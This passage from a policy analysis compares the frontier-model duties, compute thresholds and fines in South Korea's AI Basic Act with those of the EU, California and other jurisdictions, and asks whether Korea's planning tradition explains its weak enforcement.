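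Ending the grace period for Article 32 would have modest effects at first, because no known model meets the article's conditions. But MSIT could then routinely investigate a foreign company it suspected of ignoring the duty, without first having to find serious social harm. Announcing an end date would also give developers the predictability the Strategy Committee wants for them.

### What Europe and California enforce

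The European Union has already separated frontier models from other AI in this way. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The developers' duties had applied since August 2025, so they also had a year without fines, but European law, unlike Korea's, fixed the end of that year in advance.

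The EU did postpone its rules for high-risk uses. Companies that provide AI for hiring, education or credit scoring now have until December 2027 to comply, and those that build AI into medical devices or machinery have until August 2028. Korean officials can therefore cite Europe as a precedent for patience with high-impact AI, but not with frontier developers. It is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use its new powers.

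Europe also added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban gives companies a reason to prevent such images from being made, whereas the AI Basic Act would only require companies to label them.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is closer to the Korean Act in scope. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) puts SB 53's threshold at 10^26 operations, as in Korea, but the California law has none of Korea's further conditions. California also protects employees who report dangers inside a company, whereas Korean officials may decline to investigate a complaint made for private gain.

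| | South Korea | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At least 10^26 operations, the most advanced technology and likely serious effects | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for accidents, submit results to MSIT | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect models from cyberattack | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
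| Largest fine for a frontier developer | 30 million won (about $20,000), after it disobeys an order | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Korea formally requires more than California in one respect, because a covered developer must send its results to a ministry. But California's maximum fine is about fifty times higher, and the public can read the frameworks there. A comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite found two gaps in California's law, which requires no reports of near misses and has no way to combine small related incidents that might together reveal a larger danger.

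More places are adopting laws on frontier AI. ZDNet Korea reports that New York has begun registering companies for its own law, which takes effect in 2027 and requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Newsis, a Korean news agency, noted in September that South Korea had adopted a safety threshold before American AI executives began calling for slower development. It compared this threshold with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for outside evaluations whenever AI reaches certain levels of ability. The comparison makes the Korean Act look stronger than it is, because developers assess their own models under the Act and no model is known to have crossed the threshold.

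### Is the planning tradition to blame?

Korea looks weak in these comparisons, but Europe and California are demanding standards to compare it with. Schwab and colleagues compared a broader group of twenty jurisdictions, including South Korea and the EU, that have no frontier developer, meaning that, by outside estimates, no company based there had trained a model at or above California's compute threshold.

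They read the original laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills, and recorded each relevant provision separately so that a country would not get credit for a long law that requires little. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a provision did not exist, and asked experts on the jurisdictions to check the findings. The data run to 30 July 2026.

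Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities would usually have to wait for misuse before acting. Almost every public body that evaluates AI lacked the power to act on its results. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

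That last finding is consistent with Article 32, which obliges developers to assess risks, because Schwab and colleagues treat risk assessment and model evaluation as separate areas. A developer might assess a risk largely by reasoning about it, whereas an evaluation involves testing what the model can do. The Korean guidelines recommend such tests but are not binding.

By this measure, several of Korea's weaknesses are common. Like most of its counterparts, Korea's safety institute cannot stop a release. Korea also places a binding duty on frontier developers, which many countries do not. The common weaknesses are hard to blame on Korea's planning tradition, because most of the twenty do not share it to the same degree.

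The lack of a frontier developer explains some of what remains. By the mapping's definition, no Korean company had trained a model large enough for Article 32, so MSIT could not practise enforcing it on a domestic developer. Countries without such companies also have less influence over how others test models. ZDNet Korea reported in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for frontier AI to discuss testing methods and responses to accidents. Kim Myung-joo, director of Korea's AI Safety Institute, responded that Korea needed both frontier technology and evaluation skills to take part in international decisions. In July, a state-backed security institute had already called for a national system to evaluate frontier risks.

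But no jurisdiction in the mapping has a frontier developer, so the mapping cannot show how much having one matters. The EU also lacks one, yet it has binding duties with large fines. Its huge market helps, because few developers would give up European customers to avoid a rule. Korea has a smaller market and depends more on American goodwill, but its data protection regulator can impose large fines and has fined Facebook. Korea therefore chose to set low fines in the AI Basic Act, require an order before a fine, and let one ministry both promote and regulate AI.

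*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares eight jurisdictions and gives mixed evidence on whether the planning tradition led to those choices. It examines official documents and does not measure how well governments enforce them. Japan, the original developmental state, passed an AI law in 2025 that relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for companies. Singapore, where the state has also long steered industry, mainly uses voluntary guidance. But Britain, which has no comparable planning tradition, has no general AI law either and relies on existing regulators.

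Australia may soon provide a more useful comparison. Its government plans to create a dedicated regulator and to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier developers that want to do business there. It has only announced the legislation, and the details could weaken before it passes. If it passes as announced, a country with a smaller economy than the EU's and no frontier developer will have compulsory outside testing and a regulator that does not also promote the industry, both of which Korean lawmakers left out.
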